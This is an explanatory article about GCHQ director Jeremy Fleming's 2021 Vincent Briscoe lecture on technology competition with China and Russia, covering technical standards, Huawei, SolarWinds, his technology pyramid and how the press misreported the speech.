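# Jeremy Fleming's 2021 Vincent Briscoe lecture on technology competition

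## The lecture, the speaker and the occasion

On 23 April 2021 Jeremy Fleming, then director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, gave Imperial College London's annual security lecture. "A World of Possibilities: leading the way in cyber and technology" was about competition between states over technology. Fleming warned that the West faced a "moment of reckoning" because it might no longer shape the technologies it depends on.

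Fleming had planned to give the lecture in 2020, but Covid-19 prevented it. The death of the Duke of Edinburgh then ruled out a second date, which was the week before he finally spoke. He explained both delays near the start of *Director’s 2021 Vincent Briscoe Lecture* (2021), the text that GCHQ published under Crown copyright. He spoke online from the agency's headquarters in Cheltenham. Computer Weekly had previewed the speech earlier that day in *GCHQ* (2021). The published transcript ends with his thanks to the audience and does not include the questions afterwards.

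The lecture belongs to Imperial College London's Institute for Security Science and Technology and is named after Vincent Briscoe (1888–1961), an inorganic chemist at the college. According to the history of the series in Imperial's *The Vincent Briscoe Security Lecture*, he advised MI5, the domestic security service, on German secret writing in 1915. MI5's authorised historian, Christopher Andrew, credits him with the first independent scientific advice the service received. Andrew gave the first lecture in 2010, and later speakers included a former US Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of London's police. Fleming was speaking to scientists and engineers at a college that hosted two of the four cyber security research institutes his agency, GCHQ, had set up with the national research funder. He ended by asking them to think about what they could contribute.

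GCHQ intercepts communications to gather intelligence, defends British networks, and takes part in offensive operations online. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the public, businesses and government on cyber security. In 2020 GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence created the National Cyber Force for the offensive work. Ministers, rather than the director of GCHQ, decide which foreign suppliers may build a phone network and which industries get public money, often on the NCSC's advice. Much of what Fleming proposed in 2021 was therefore for ministers to decide.

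Fleming was a career intelligence officer, but he had not trained as a technologist or come up through GCHQ. He joined MI5 in 1993 after some years in finance. According to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary appoints new GCHQ Director* (March 2017), he sat on MI5's board from 2005 with responsibility for technology, was seconded to the Home Office in 2007 to lead the revision of the counter-terrorism strategy, and was later responsible for preparing MI5 for the 2012 Olympics. He became deputy head of MI5 in 2013 and moved to GCHQ in the spring of 2017. A 2022 biography from the defence think tank RUSI credits him with overseeing the creation of the NCSC, which is a little generous, since the 2017 announcement includes thanks to his predecessor, Robert Hannigan, for helping to set it up. Fleming left GCHQ in 2023 and was succeeded by Anne Keast-Butler, who had also been a deputy head of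 MI5.

### How a technical standard comes about

Much of the lecture concerns technical standards, which are agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together. Most people use them all day without noticing. A laptop from one company can connect to another company's wireless router because both makers followed the WiFi standard, formally called 802.11. The standard covers, among other things, how devices share the airwaves and encrypt what they send.

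The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, develops the WiFi standard. Anyone who wants to change the standard first needs a project authorisation from IEEE's standards board. A task group then writes a draft. One recent group has been working on an amendment for "ultra high reliability". The whole 802.11 working group votes on the draft, which needs more than 75 per cent approval, according to IEEE's *WG Ballot Instructions*. Members attach comments, the drafters try to resolve them, and the same voters review the revised text, for as many rounds as needed. A further ballot follows among people who have asked to take part. IEEE's *Standards Working Groups* gives the threshold for this ballot as at least 75 per cent and requires a specific technical comment with every vote against.

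In other bodies, the voters are countries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country, usually the national standards institute. Each member chooses which technical committees to join. A draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

At IEEE, a company gains influence by sending capable engineers, year after year, who write the text and earn votes. At ISO, a government needs its national body to find allies among other national bodies. In both places, it is much easier to block a draft than to get one approved. If 100 members of the WiFi group vote yes or no, 25 noes are enough to hold a draft up. By the time anyone votes, the drafters have already made most of the choices.

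A company can benefit commercially from influencing a standard. If the standard resembles what its engineers have already built, it can sell compliant products while rivals are still redesigning theirs. If the standard requires a technique on which it holds a patent, other makers generally have to pay for a licence. A state may want those advantages for its own companies. It may also care about the design itself, because a mobile network standard determines things like what location information the network can obtain about a phone and how strongly it protects a call. Once operators have put up thousands of masts, changing such a choice is slow and expensive. Approval doesn't guarantee that anyone will adopt a standard, though, and many published standards go unused.

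### The Integrated Review, Huawei and SolarWinds

Fleming's listeners had three recent events to connect with all this. He named two of them himself.

One was the Integrated Review, the government's plan for security, defence, development and foreign policy, published on 16 March. The first of its four objectives was "strategic advantage through science and technology". Times Higher Education's *UK ‘science superpower’ status to bring ‘strategic advantage’* (2021) highlighted for university readers the review's description of science as "an arena of systemic competition". The full text, the UK government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), promises to raise research spending across the economy to 2.4 per cent of GDP by 2027 and to provide at least £800 million for a new agency to fund high-risk research. The government also expected "intense competition over the development of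 rules, norms and standards" and undertook to take part in the industry-led work of writing technical standards.

The Review introduced a scheme called "own-collaborate-access" for deciding where to put effort. Britain would *own* some technologies, leading them from discovery through to large-scale manufacture. It would *collaborate* on others, where it had something distinctive to offer its partners. It would seek *access* to the rest by buying or making deals. Priority would go to fields that promised the greatest benefit, and to fields where Britain could lead or where relying on "non-allied sources of supply" carried unacceptable risk. According to the Review, even owning a technology would always involve some collaboration and access. The Review illustrated the scheme with quantum computing, engineering biology and AI. Fleming endorsed the Review in his lecture and offered his own three-level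 ranking, which partly overlaps with the Review's scheme.

The event he did not name was the reversal over Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In January 2020 ministers had decided that "high risk vendors", a category that included Huawei, could stay in Britain's 5G mobile networks. Under the UK government's *New plans to safeguard country’s telecoms network*, such suppliers could provide no more than 35 per cent of the access network, the outer part that links phones to masts, and none of the sensitive core. The NCSC's experts thought they could manage the remaining risk.

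The government abandoned the policy six months later. In May 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from products built with American semiconductor technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain around parts the centre had too little confidence in, and that the centre could no longer guarantee the security of the equipment. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, published on 14 July, announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered the removal of all existing Huawei equipment from the 5G networks by the end of 2027. The removal is still under way, and Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, reported that it had taken longer than the industry expected, with the deadline unchanged.

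The government's stated reason for acting against Huawei was that an American decision had changed which components the company could use in its equipment. This was narrower than a finding that Chinese equipment was dangerous. Britain's choice of supplier depended on Washington as well as Beijing, and it was limited by how few suppliers there were. On the same day, ministers gave broadband companies more time to stop buying Huawei's fibre equipment, because they did not want those companies to rely on a single alternative. Anyone who wants Britain to control its own technology has to deal with its dependence on both foreign governments and a small number of suppliers.

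The most recent of the three was the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer networks. According to Ashdown (2021), the attackers put a backdoor, a hidden way in, into an Orion update that customers then installed during routine maintenance. The campaign came to light in December 2020. On 15 April 2021, eight days before the lecture, Britain and the United States attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. In *Russia*, the UK government's announcement that day, the NCSC judged that the SVR was "highly likely" to be responsible. The NCSC rated the overall impact in Britain as low and had found only a handful of public bodies among the targets.

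Fleming said the attribution had come "just last week", and his sentence on Russia's "pattern of malign behaviour" repeats the government's announcement almost word for word. The case is awkward for his larger subject because the Russians compromised software made by a company in Britain's closest ally. A rule of buying only from friendly countries would not have stopped the attack.

### What he had already said in Singapore

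Fleming had spoken about China before. On 25 February 2019 he gave a lecture in Singapore for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, that contained much of the 2021 argument in an earlier form. Computer Weekly's *Cyber power needs wider discussion, says GCHQ director* has the fullest account. Fleming said that governments had to understand "the opportunities and threats from China's technological offer", and called China's place in globalised technology a "first order strategic challenge", much bigger than one equipment company. He also proposed an early version of the ranking he gave at Imperial, in which governments would sort Chinese technology into what they could embrace, what needed risk management, and what would always need "a sovereign, or allied, solution".

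At the time, Britain had not yet decided what to do about 5G. Fleming said that GCHQ's supervision of Huawei had revealed significant problems with the company's security practices. He set three conditions for safe networks, whoever the supplier: better security across the telecoms industry, networks that could contain the damage from a breach, and a sustainable range of suppliers. He defended the third on economic grounds, arguing that any excessively dominant company lacks the incentive to take security seriously, as The Register's *China's tech giants are a security threat to the UK* reported that day. This argument applies equally to American, European and Chinese companies.

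Fleming also discussed standards in Singapore, where he called on countries to "converge" on definitions, regulation, industry standards and norms of behaviour, and spoke of shaping the debate with partners, allies "and even our adversaries". In 2021 he instead described campaigns to dominate the organisations that write the standards. The decisions on Huawei and the Integrated Review came between the two speeches and probably explain some of his harder tone, though he did not say so.

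In the Singapore speech, Fleming had talked of protecting the "digital homeland". The Register reported that the phrase alarmed defenders of the open internet, who took it to imply that a network could have national borders, an idea they associated with China and Russia. He used the phrase twice more at Imperial.

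## Fleming's argument

Fleming began his argument at Imperial by saying that the West had long driven and largely owned the development of technology. He described a "virtuous circle" in which governments and companies invested, found new markets and paid for more research. The countries involved held similar values, so the standards for a new technology tended to be the same everywhere, which encouraged trade. The leading countries grew richer and more secure, which attracted more investment.

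Fleming said that era was over because "significant technology leadership is moving East". He offered no measure of leadership. His figures were about use: 63 per cent of the world's people were online, more than half of all internet users were in Asia, and the world would create and consume about 74 zettabytes (74 billion terabytes) of data that year, up from two zettabytes in 2010. These figures show that digital technology matters to more people than it used to, but they are weak evidence of who leads it.

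Most of Fleming's argument rests on values. The virtuous circle does not require the leading country to be a democracy, and it could presumably work just as well for China. Fleming worried that states with "illiberal values" would build those values into standards and products that everyone else came to rely on. Traffic monitoring shows how equipment can carry values. A council can measure how busy a junction is with a sensor in the road that counts vehicles or a camera that reads every number plate, but the camera also records who drove where. If the standard for traffic systems assumes such cameras, every city that buys a compliant system gets that record too, whether or not anyone there wanted it.

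Fleming framed his argument with an analogy to evolution, which he admitted to borrowing. States, companies and individuals were animals competing in a digital ecosystem, Britain was a "big animal", and those that failed to adapt would lose out. The analogy adds urgency but suits his purpose rather badly, because he wanted Britain and its allies to keep writing many of the rules of technology, and animals do not write the rules of natural selection.

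### The app and the operating system

Fleming used a phone analogy to explain how the threats from Russia and China differ. Russian activity was like a vulnerability in one app, which is potentially serious, but the owner can probably use a different app. China's size and technological weight gave it the potential to control "the global operating system". An operating system is the underlying software that controls what each app may do and which data it can reach, so an owner who distrusts it cannot avoid the problem by deleting an app.

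The comparison concerns how far the harm could spread and how hard it would be to escape. It does not rank the two countries by immediate danger, and in the same passage Fleming called Russia "the most acute threat" to Britain's security. He was also careful to speak only of China's potential for control.

Even so, by using the image of an operating system, Fleming assumes a kind of control that he needed to show was possible. One company writes a phone's operating system and can change it when it likes. Outside China, nearly all phones run on one from Apple or Google, both American companies. Nobody owns the standards behind the world's networks in that way, and a determined minority can usually block a new standard.

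Fleming did not go through the steps China would need to turn its size into something like control of an operating system, though each is possible. Chinese companies would have to use their large home market to make products that are cheaper or better than other people's. Their engineers would have to get their designs into international standards over rivals' objections. Enough buyers elsewhere would have to adopt those standards to make switching expensive. The designs would also have to give Beijing some power that users could not remove, such as access to data or the ability to cut off a service.

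Fleming described China in general terms as an early user of many new technologies, with its own vision of cyberspace and an active role in debates about international rules. He said it used "all elements of state power" to influence design and dominate markets, often pushing out smaller firms. He attributed this to pressures including a growing population, the need for economic growth and China's own sense of the threats it faced. He also spoke of "concerted campaigns" to dominate standards bodies, but did not name any body or standard that a state had captured.

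Secrecy explains little of the missing detail in the 2021 lecture, though an intelligence chief may have reasons for leaving details out. Eighteen months later, in a RUSI lecture titled *If China is the Question, What is the Answer?*, Fleming (2022) said that nobody needed GCHQ's covert intelligence to see what was happening. This time he named a body, the International Telecommunication Union (the United Nations agency for telecoms), and a proposal, "New IP", a Chinese plan to change some of the principles on which the internet works. He thought the plan would have given governments more control over the network and more ability to track people, and added that it had "not taken root". The case is decent evidence both that China wanted to rewrite a basic standard and that other countries could stop it.

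The 2022 lecture also suggests how market size might turn into influence. Some countries buy cheap Chinese technology, sometimes with Chinese loans, and Beijing could later use its monopoly "to demand compliance in international fora". Fleming said Beijing had already used its influence over smaller nations in votes on technology. Such influence would matter most in bodies where countries vote, and much less at IEEE, where they do not.

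### Smart cities and digital currencies

The Imperial lecture gives two examples of technologies that could bring unwelcome values with them. One is the smart city, which uses networked sensors and cameras to run services such as traffic and power. Fleming said that some states were using shared concerns like climate change to gain footholds in new markets, and he cited smart cities, which promise less waste and pollution. Ideally, they would record "everything about things, but nothing about individuals". He saw a risk that Britain would import technology that "hardwires data collection".

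Surveillance becomes possible when someone combines records from different devices. A parking sensor, a ticket reader and a street camera each collect fairly mundane data, but their combined records, with times and places attached, can show where a person lives, works and spends the evening. Fleming made this point before the lecture in an interview for the BBC's *GCHQ chief warns of tech 'moment of reckoning'*, saying that the data people use to navigate a city "could be used to track us". The BBC noted that British councils had already bought cameras from Chinese companies.

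A few weeks later the NCSC's *Connected Places* (2021), guidance for local authorities, described the route in more detail. It warns, without naming a country, that a foreign government could work through a supplier to extract data from a British city or disrupt its services. The government might have leverage through a parent company's shareholding, press directors or staff whom its laws oblige to help its intelligence services, or read data that the supplier stores in its territory or sends through it.

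None of those routes depends on an illiberal standard. A supplier could hand over data from a well-designed Western system. Fleming treated bad design and untrustworthy suppliers as one problem, but they need different remedies. Influence over standards helps with design. For suppliers, the NCSC advises councils to avoid keeping unnecessary copies of data, know where the rest is, and work out in advance how easily they could switch suppliers.

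His other example was government digital currencies. Cash leaves no central record of who spent it, but the operator of a digital currency can, depending on the design, keep a ledger of who paid whom, how much and when, and may be able to block a payment. Fleming thought such currencies could make finance more resilient and competitive, but that without liberal values in the design they could allow "significant intrusions" into the lives of citizens and companies, and of those who did business with them abroad. For example, a foreign exporter who accepted the currency would also appear in the ledger.

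He did not say at Imperial which currency he had in mind. In a later Financial Times interview, summarised by Rolfe in *UK's GCHQ raises fears of China's digital renminbi project*, he spoke of a hostile state being able to "surveil transactions" and control what people did with the money. Officials at China's central bank speak of "controllable anonymity" and do not promise complete anonymity. According to DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, the degree of anonymity depends on the size of the payment. Central Banking's *Digital yuan project should rethink anonymity, paper urges* describes the bank's principle as anonymity for small payments and traceability for large ones. It also reports that researchers at University College London questioned whether the small-value wallets were really anonymous.

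Banks in democracies also trace large payments, usually to catch money launderers. The two systems differ partly in design, which determines who may read the ledger, and partly in law, which determines whether a court can stop them. Better technical standards would settle only the design.

### Weaknesses closer to home

Besides the actions of other states, Fleming blamed three existing weaknesses in the digital world. Governments had not agreed on norms of behaviour online, which left illiberal states free to "wreak havoc". The internet's designers had thought about access before security, so it spread everywhere and much of it is easy to break into. Companies, which in his view had "rightly led the way", naturally invested in standards that served their commercial interests, which sometimes differed from those of ordinary citizens.

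Insecure design and corporate self-interest would persist even if the West kept its lead, because Western engineers and companies are responsible for much of both. Fleming's diagnosis therefore gives weaker support to the "moment of reckoning" he drew from it.

Fleming was more persuasive when he talked to the BBC about 5G. He said that argument "was really lost a decade ago", when Western nations decided against investing in the underlying infrastructure, and as a result "we just didn't have the choices". On this account, Britain's trouble over Huawei began with Western investment decisions and did not require anyone to capture a standard. This explanation is less dramatic than the one about the operating system, but it leads more directly to his proposals.

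### Allies, markets and skills

Fleming argued that Britain could outperform its adversaries only by working with others. *GCHQ Director*, Brogan's report of the lecture for Imperial, quotes him as saying that "pulling up the draw-bridge is obviously not an option." He said Britain needed overseas investment and digital trade, and that problems like pandemics called for a global response. He wanted Britain to work with "like-minded" countries on standards, on the law governing cyber operations, and on protecting research and supply chains.

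Fleming did not discuss what happens when like-minded countries want different things. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence and Security Industrial Strategy* (2021), published a month earlier, acknowledges that the allies with whom Britain develops equipment may often be backing its competitors in export markets.

Fleming also wanted the state to do more to create markets. On this point he quoted the economist Mariana Mazzucato as saying that governments must do things "not even envisioned and therefore not done at all". Mazzucato (2015), in *Building the Entrepreneurial State*, takes the end of that phrase from John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1926 that governments should leave alone what individuals were already doing and do what nobody was doing.

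Economists commonly hold that governments should intervene only where markets fail, as with pollution or basic research, and only if the gains outweigh the costs. Mazzucato finds this too narrow. She argues that public money created new markets by paying for the early, risky work behind the internet, GPS and the touch screen, which private investors had avoided. She accepts that a state taking such risks will often fail. The US government lent money to the green technology companies Tesla, which succeeded, and Solyndra, which collapsed. Mazzucato asks whether taxpayers should have borne the loss on Solyndra while making nothing from Tesla's profits.

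Fleming adopted Mazzucato's point about risk but left out her demand that the public share in the rewards and her call for more democratic debate about which direction the state should choose. In the Integrated Review, which he supported, the UK government describes its role as "an enabler of the private sector", which is close to the "facilitating" role Mazzucato complains about. In a later policy paper, the government moves some way towards her position, saying that ministers must be prepared "to intervene to shape markets" where necessary. Her examples do not make the choice of market any easier, however, because a list of the publicly funded parts in a smartphone includes only successes, and a minister must decide what to back before knowing what will succeed.

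On skills, Fleming could point to work GCHQ was already doing. Its CyberFirst programme had provided courses, online learning and competitions to over 140,000 pupils, and more than 90 per cent of the students on its bursaries went straight into full-time cyber security jobs. Over 40 start-ups had completed GCHQ's accelerator programmes, raising £100 million and creating more than 500 jobs. These are good results for an intelligence agency's sideline, but they are very small compared with what he said China was doing.

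### The technology pyramid

Fleming's most practical proposal was a three-level pyramid for deciding how much control Britain needs over a given technology.

The top level is the "very small percentage" of technologies that must be "truly sovereign". Fleming's example was parts of the cryptography that protects Britain's most sensitive information and capabilities. He did not explain why, but the reason is fairly clear. If a foreign company made the equipment that encrypts military orders, Britain would have to trust that the company had left no hidden weakness in it. Fleming named three tools the government can use at this level: special procurement rules, support for a domestic market, and legal powers to restrict hostile foreign investment.

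Cryptography also shows that a state that wants domestic suppliers but restricts whom they may sell to has to support them itself. The Stack (2021), a technology news site, explained in its report of the lecture that Britain relies on fairly small private companies for this work. The government bans them from exporting certain products, yet its own buying is often inconsistent, and many of the companies have chafed at the resulting financial limits. The Ministry of Defence promised in its strategy to give such firms a single coherent view of future needs so that they could plan their investment. It also said that the government funds applied research and works only with companies that pass the NCSC's checks.

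Submarine nuclear reactors might also belong at the top level, although Fleming did not mention them. Rolls-Royce makes them in Derby, and the Ministry of Defence lists nuclear work, along with cryptography and offensive cyber, among the "strategic imperatives" to keep in Britain. Even in nuclear work, Britain is not fully independent. It is working with the United States to make sure its new warheads fit the Trident missile system and an American aeroshell, the casing that protects a warhead.

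The middle level covers a broader set of technologies for which Britain needs a choice of suppliers, typically from countries that share its values. Fleming wanted the government to encourage that diversity and to use British research to win a place in the global supply. He also wanted security designed in from the start and early-stage research protected from hostile states. 5G equipment illustrates this level, though he did not assign it to one. After the ban on Huawei, British networks could still buy from Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, and City A.M.'s *UK spooks warn councils over ‘smart city’ cyber attack threat* reported that a new taskforce was looking for more suppliers. Britain can manage without a major phone mast maker of its own as long as it can buy from someone else when one supplier becomes unacceptable.

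All other technology is at the bottom level, where Britain would use its "economic clout" as a market to get consumers a good deal and make products safe for all users. Home WiFi routers could be an example. Many companies make them, and the government could require every router on sale to meet the same basic security rules, wherever it came from.

Fleming told the BBC that Britain would need complete control of a technology in only a relatively small number of areas. The pyramid is partly an argument against trying to own too much, which fits with his refusal to close Britain off. But he gave no test for deciding what belongs at each level. He also put "spotting opportunities for building ecosystems critical to our future" at the top, next to cryptography. Spotting opportunities is an activity rather than a technology, and an ambitious minister could use it to justify sovereign status for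 almost anything promising.

The pyramid also leaves out whether Britain can make a given technology. The Integrated Review's own-collaborate-access scheme is better here because, as the Institute for Manufacturing's *Own-collaborate-access framework* explains, the choice depends on both how much control the country needs and its realistic prospects of developing the capability. In 2022 Fleming said that advanced computer chips enable everything from smartphones to the weapons defending Ukraine, that Taiwan supplies the world with them, and that Britain could not recreate manufacturing on that scale. By need, chips might belong near the top of his pyramid, but Britain cannot make enough of them and would not easily find another supplier like Taiwan.

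## How the press reported the speech, and the first replies

Many people learned of Fleming's lecture from reports written before he gave it. Journalists based these on advance passages from the text and, it seems, a short summary. The BBC also interviewed him. Fleming gave the speech on the Friday afternoon and then answered questions, but GCHQ left his answers out of the published transcript. Reporters often did not distinguish between the advance material, the interview, the speech and the answers. Some of the most common claims in the coverage, including nearly everything about AI, are not in the speech.

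### The previews

The Independent published its preview, *China and Russia could win ‘moment of reckoning’ over control of internet* (Sengupta, 2021), at 7.41 that morning. It opened with the risk that Britain and its allies would lose control of the internet to China and Russia. The Financial Times preview, which the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP reposted, led on a race to protect future technologies from the two countries. The preview also linked the speech to Boris Johnson's plan for a "D10" group of ten democracies to rival China in technology. Computer Weekly, a trade publication, led on the need for investment.

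The Financial Times, Computer Weekly and the Independent all quoted Fleming calling Britain a "big animal in the digital world". Outside the quotation marks, the Financial Times and Computer Weekly both said he was worried about the freedom of the internet, and Computer Weekly and the Independent both said he called for sovereign technologies. Neither phrase is in the transcript. The most likely explanation is that the journalists were paraphrasing the same summary, whose author had simplified the speech.

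Even the direct quotations need some care. In the transcript and in Computer Weekly, Fleming attributes Britain's prosperity to the benefits of "interconnected, digital technologies". In Sengupta's version, the sentence ends with the benefits of "a safer, stronger and more prosperous UK", which makes it circular, presumably because somebody joined two sentences by accident.

The extracts also explain a disagreement over China. The Guardian said in its preview that Fleming did not name the country. The other three named it, but only in their own paraphrases, not in the passages they quoted. Bennett, in *The west has to go it alone on security*, a New Zealand blog post, noticed that the name was missing from the speech notes in the Guardian but appeared in The Register's report of the actual speech. In the transcript Fleming names China four times, all in his passage on threats from other states,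 which includes a comparison to a phone's operating system. That passage was evidently not in the extracts, so the Guardian's statement was true of what journalists had received but not of the speech he gave.

### Reports after the speech

AP reported Fleming's argument more closely than the other news agencies did. It led with the danger of the West losing control of key technologies, and it explained his worry that states could build illiberal values into standards that everyone else relies on.

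The British news agency PA led its report with Russia. The report, which LBC published as *Russia and China remain most acute threat to UK security* (2021), correctly quotes Fleming as calling Russia the most acute threat, but the headline applies that description to both countries. PA also wrote that technology leadership was moving to "countries like Russia and China", but Fleming had said only that it was moving East. He did not suggest that Russia was becoming a technology leader, and his comparison between an app and an operating system, which PA quoted in full, depends on the two countries being different.

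Reuters rewrote its story during the day, and other outlets carried different versions. iTnews' *West faces a moment of reckoning over technology* is an early version, based on text "released ahead of delivery". The South China Morning Post's *UK cyber spy chief warns China’s tech power could allow it to* dates from after the speech and mentions the "operating system" in its first sentence. The Cyprus Mail's version is probably later, since it adds remarks from the question session.

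Trade reporters then mixed material from the lecture with material from Fleming's BBC interview. ITPro's *The West faces “a moment of reckoning” in technology and cyber security* quotes him calling smart cities a "fantastic opportunity" alongside lines from the lecture, although he said this to the BBC. Broersma's *GCHQ Boss* says he raised concerns about 5G at Imperial, but those came from the same interview. In the lecture transcript, Fleming mentions 5G twice, both times in passing.

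The reports differ in what they led with, but they agree more than they should on what Britain must control for itself.

| Report | Opening point | Technologies Britain should control |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, in SGGP | A race to protect future technologies from China and Russia | "areas such as quantum computing" |
| The Independent, by Sengupta | Losing control of the internet | "quantum cryptography" among others |
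| Computer Weekly | The need to invest | "areas such as quantum cryptography" |
| Reuters, in iTnews | Competitors such as China controlling key technologies | "quantum, including cryptographic technologies" |
| AP | The West losing control of key technologies | Quantum computing and cryptographic technology |
| PA, in LBC | Russia as the most acute threat | "key areas like quantum" |

Fleming gave "elements of the cryptographic technologies" as his example for the top of his pyramid, without mentioning quantum. The Stack quoted the passage correctly. Anyone who relied on the other reports would have thought he wanted Britain to own a large and expensive field of research.

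### Artificial intelligence

Fleming mentions AI three times in the transcript, but he does not say in any of those places that China might dominate AI or that Britain must own it. Near the start, he says GCHQ has become more prominent in debates on everything from 5G to "the ethical questions surrounding the use of Artificial Intelligence". Later he says Britain can be proud of its innovations in "everything from AI, to biosciences and beyond". Towards the end, when he asks the scientists in his audience for help, he lists AI with cyber security, quantum computing and whatever big innovation comes next.

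The mention of ethics refers to GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, published two months earlier, which sets out how the agency intended to use AI in intelligence work. Northumbria University's *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'* dates the report to 25 February 2021. GCHQ wanted software to collate information from many sources and highlight the significant parts for analysts, who would still make the decisions. It called this "augmented intelligence".

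In the paper, GCHQ also promised to assess whether any intrusion on privacy was necessary and proportionate, both when staff trained or tested a system on operational data and when they ran the finished system on it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees the intelligence agencies, could audit those assessments. GCHQ promised to minimise bias and accepted that an AI system left unmanaged would reflect the assumptions of the people who made it.

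Fleming wrote in the foreword that AI would be "at the heart of our future ability to protect the UK", so lack of interest does not explain why he gave it only a small place in the lecture. He also wrote of Britain's "global leadership in AI and data science", which contrasts with what Reuters reported in April.

The early Reuters version in iTnews said "Britain's spies believe" that China could within decades dominate all the key emerging technologies, particularly AI, synthetic biology and genetics. Reuters quoted no one and named no source for this, though it may well have had good sources. The sentence was published before Fleming spoke, so it cannot have come from his answers to questions. The South China Morning Post kept the wording. The Cyprus Mail version leaves out the spies and has Fleming himself warning of a battle for control of "technologies such as artificial intelligence,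 synthetic biology and genetics". The published transcript contains no such warning, nor the words "synthetic biology" or "genetics". An editor shortening the story probably merged the background with the speech.

The claim then spread under Fleming's name. Broersma repeated the list as something Fleming had said. Paul, in *GCHQ Chief Says UK Faces Technological “Moment of Reckoning”*, presented it as advice, reporting that Fleming thought it vital to invest in "quantum cryptography, artificial intelligence and genetics". This appears to combine the Computer Weekly preview with the Reuters list. ITPro also reported that Fleming called for more investment in AI.

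The Guardian made a separate mistake when it included AI and bioscience among the "sovereign technologies" Britain would need. Fleming mentions the two together once, as innovations to be proud of, and never assigns either to a level of his pyramid. Their inclusion would have seemed natural to anyone who remembered the Integrated Review's examples, which included AI and engineering biology.

### Two kinds of cryptography

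Fleming mentions quantum computing twice in the transcript, first as an example of the emerging technologies that make the digital world harder to manage, and again in his closing list. The summary for journalists probably used wording close to that of Reuters, "quantum, including cryptographic technologies". Computer Weekly and the Independent seem to have shortened this to "quantum cryptography", which is a different technology from the one GCHQ was recommending.

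Quantum cryptography usually means using quantum physics to share a secret key. In the best-known method, the sender encodes random bits in single particles of light, choosing at random between two ways of encoding each one. The receiver measures each particle, also choosing at random between two ways of measuring. The two then compare their choices over an ordinary channel and keep only the bits for which the choices matched. Anyone who measured the particles along the way would disturb some of them, so the sender and receiver check a sample of their bits and throw the key away if they find too many errors. They need special equipment, a link that can carry the particles, and some other way to be sure whom they are talking to.

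Quantum-resistant cryptography, also called post-quantum cryptography, runs on ordinary computers. It is meant to replace today's public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that share no secret agree on a key or check each other's identity. Much of today's public-key cryptography relies on problems that are hard for ordinary computers, such as factoring very large numbers, but that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve quickly. The replacements use different mathematical problems that experts believe would be too hard for a quantum computer as well. The NCSC recommends this approach and says many existing PCs and phones could adopt it through a software update, although it calls the wider migration "a very complicated undertaking".

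After the lecture, Fleming talked about the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption. The Deccan Herald quotes him as saying that quantum computing was "coming closer", though still some way off "depending on who you talk to", and that "we need to be designing quantum-resistant algorithms". He was also worried that an adversary with such a machine could "look back at things that we currently think are secure". A hostile agency can copy encrypted messages now and store them until a machine can read them. If a secret has to last for twenty years and the machine arrives in ten, better encryption introduced at that point won't protect the copies already taken.

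The NCSC has since given organisations a timetable, which The Quantum Insider's *UK Sets Timeline, Road Map for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* reported in March 2025. By 2028, organisations should identify the cryptographic services that need upgrading and make a plan. They should carry out the most urgent upgrades between 2028 and 2031, and finish moving all systems, services and products to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. At the end of 2026, they are still in the planning phase.

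### Taylor and Beijing

The best early comment came from Emily Taylor, an associate fellow of the foreign affairs think tank Chatham House and chief executive of Oxford Information Labs. She told the Financial Times, in the preview that SGGP reposted, that countries like Britain were emerging from a "pure containment strategy" towards China and starting to ask how to cope when one of the technological superpowers "doesn't share our values in any way". Her answer was investment, creativity and "building up your own capacities". In a short notice on her company's website, *Jeremy Fleming's speech on China and Tech*, Taylor (2021) describes moving beyond containment as something Britain needs to do, whereas the newspaper reported that this was already happening.

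Taylor's point holds on either reading, because the ban on Huawei removed a supplier from British networks without creating another. Fleming had told the BBC much the same about the shortage of choices in 5G, so she was supporting his case more than criticising it.

Taylor also warned that quantum computers could make existing encryption "completely useless", which overstates the danger because they mainly threaten public-key methods. But she recognised that a country developing quantum computers must separately protect its secrets from them, a distinction that much of the coverage did not make.

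China's reply also came before the speech. At the Foreign Ministry's press conference on 23 April, a Bloomberg reporter said that Fleming was "going to" warn that the competing world views of China and Russia threatened the freedom and security of the internet. The reporter did not mention standards. Zhao Lijian, the ministry's spokesperson, called the remarks "groundless" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on April 23, 2021*, 2021). He said that people investigating cyber incidents need enough evidence, because online actors are hard to trace, and that Western countries like the US and Britain were "empires of hacking and tapping". AP's translation is "the true empires of hacking and tapping". AP placed the reply in the middle of its report of the speech, which makes Zhao appear to be answering arguments he had not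 yet heard.

The charge that British and American agencies hack on an enormous scale does not answer Fleming's point about standards. Even if it is true, China could still be trying to dominate the bodies that set standards. Zhao's demand for evidence would have been a better reply if he had applied it to this point, because Fleming named no body that a state had captured.

The charge does have some force against Fleming's assumption that people are safer when the West shapes technology. GCHQ itself intercepts communications, and a buyer in a third country might reasonably distrust equipment from either side. Fleming argued that Britain uses its cyber powers "legally and proportionately", and he cited a UN special rapporteur's report to show that the law governing GCHQ was world-leading. This probably reassures people in Britain more than it would reassure that buyer.

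Zhao came closest to discussing standards when he promoted China's Global Initiative on Data Security, launched in September 2020, as "a Chinese solution to the formulation of global data governance rules". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs thus agreed with Fleming's planned remark that China was playing strongly into the debate about international rules.

### The phrase returns

Fleming used the phrase "moment of reckoning" again on 11 May, when he opened CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference. In *Director GCHQ's Speech at CYBERUK 2021 Online* (Fleming, 2021), he used it twice, acknowledged that he was repeating himself, and said he was "optimistic about our response". He did not name Russia or China.

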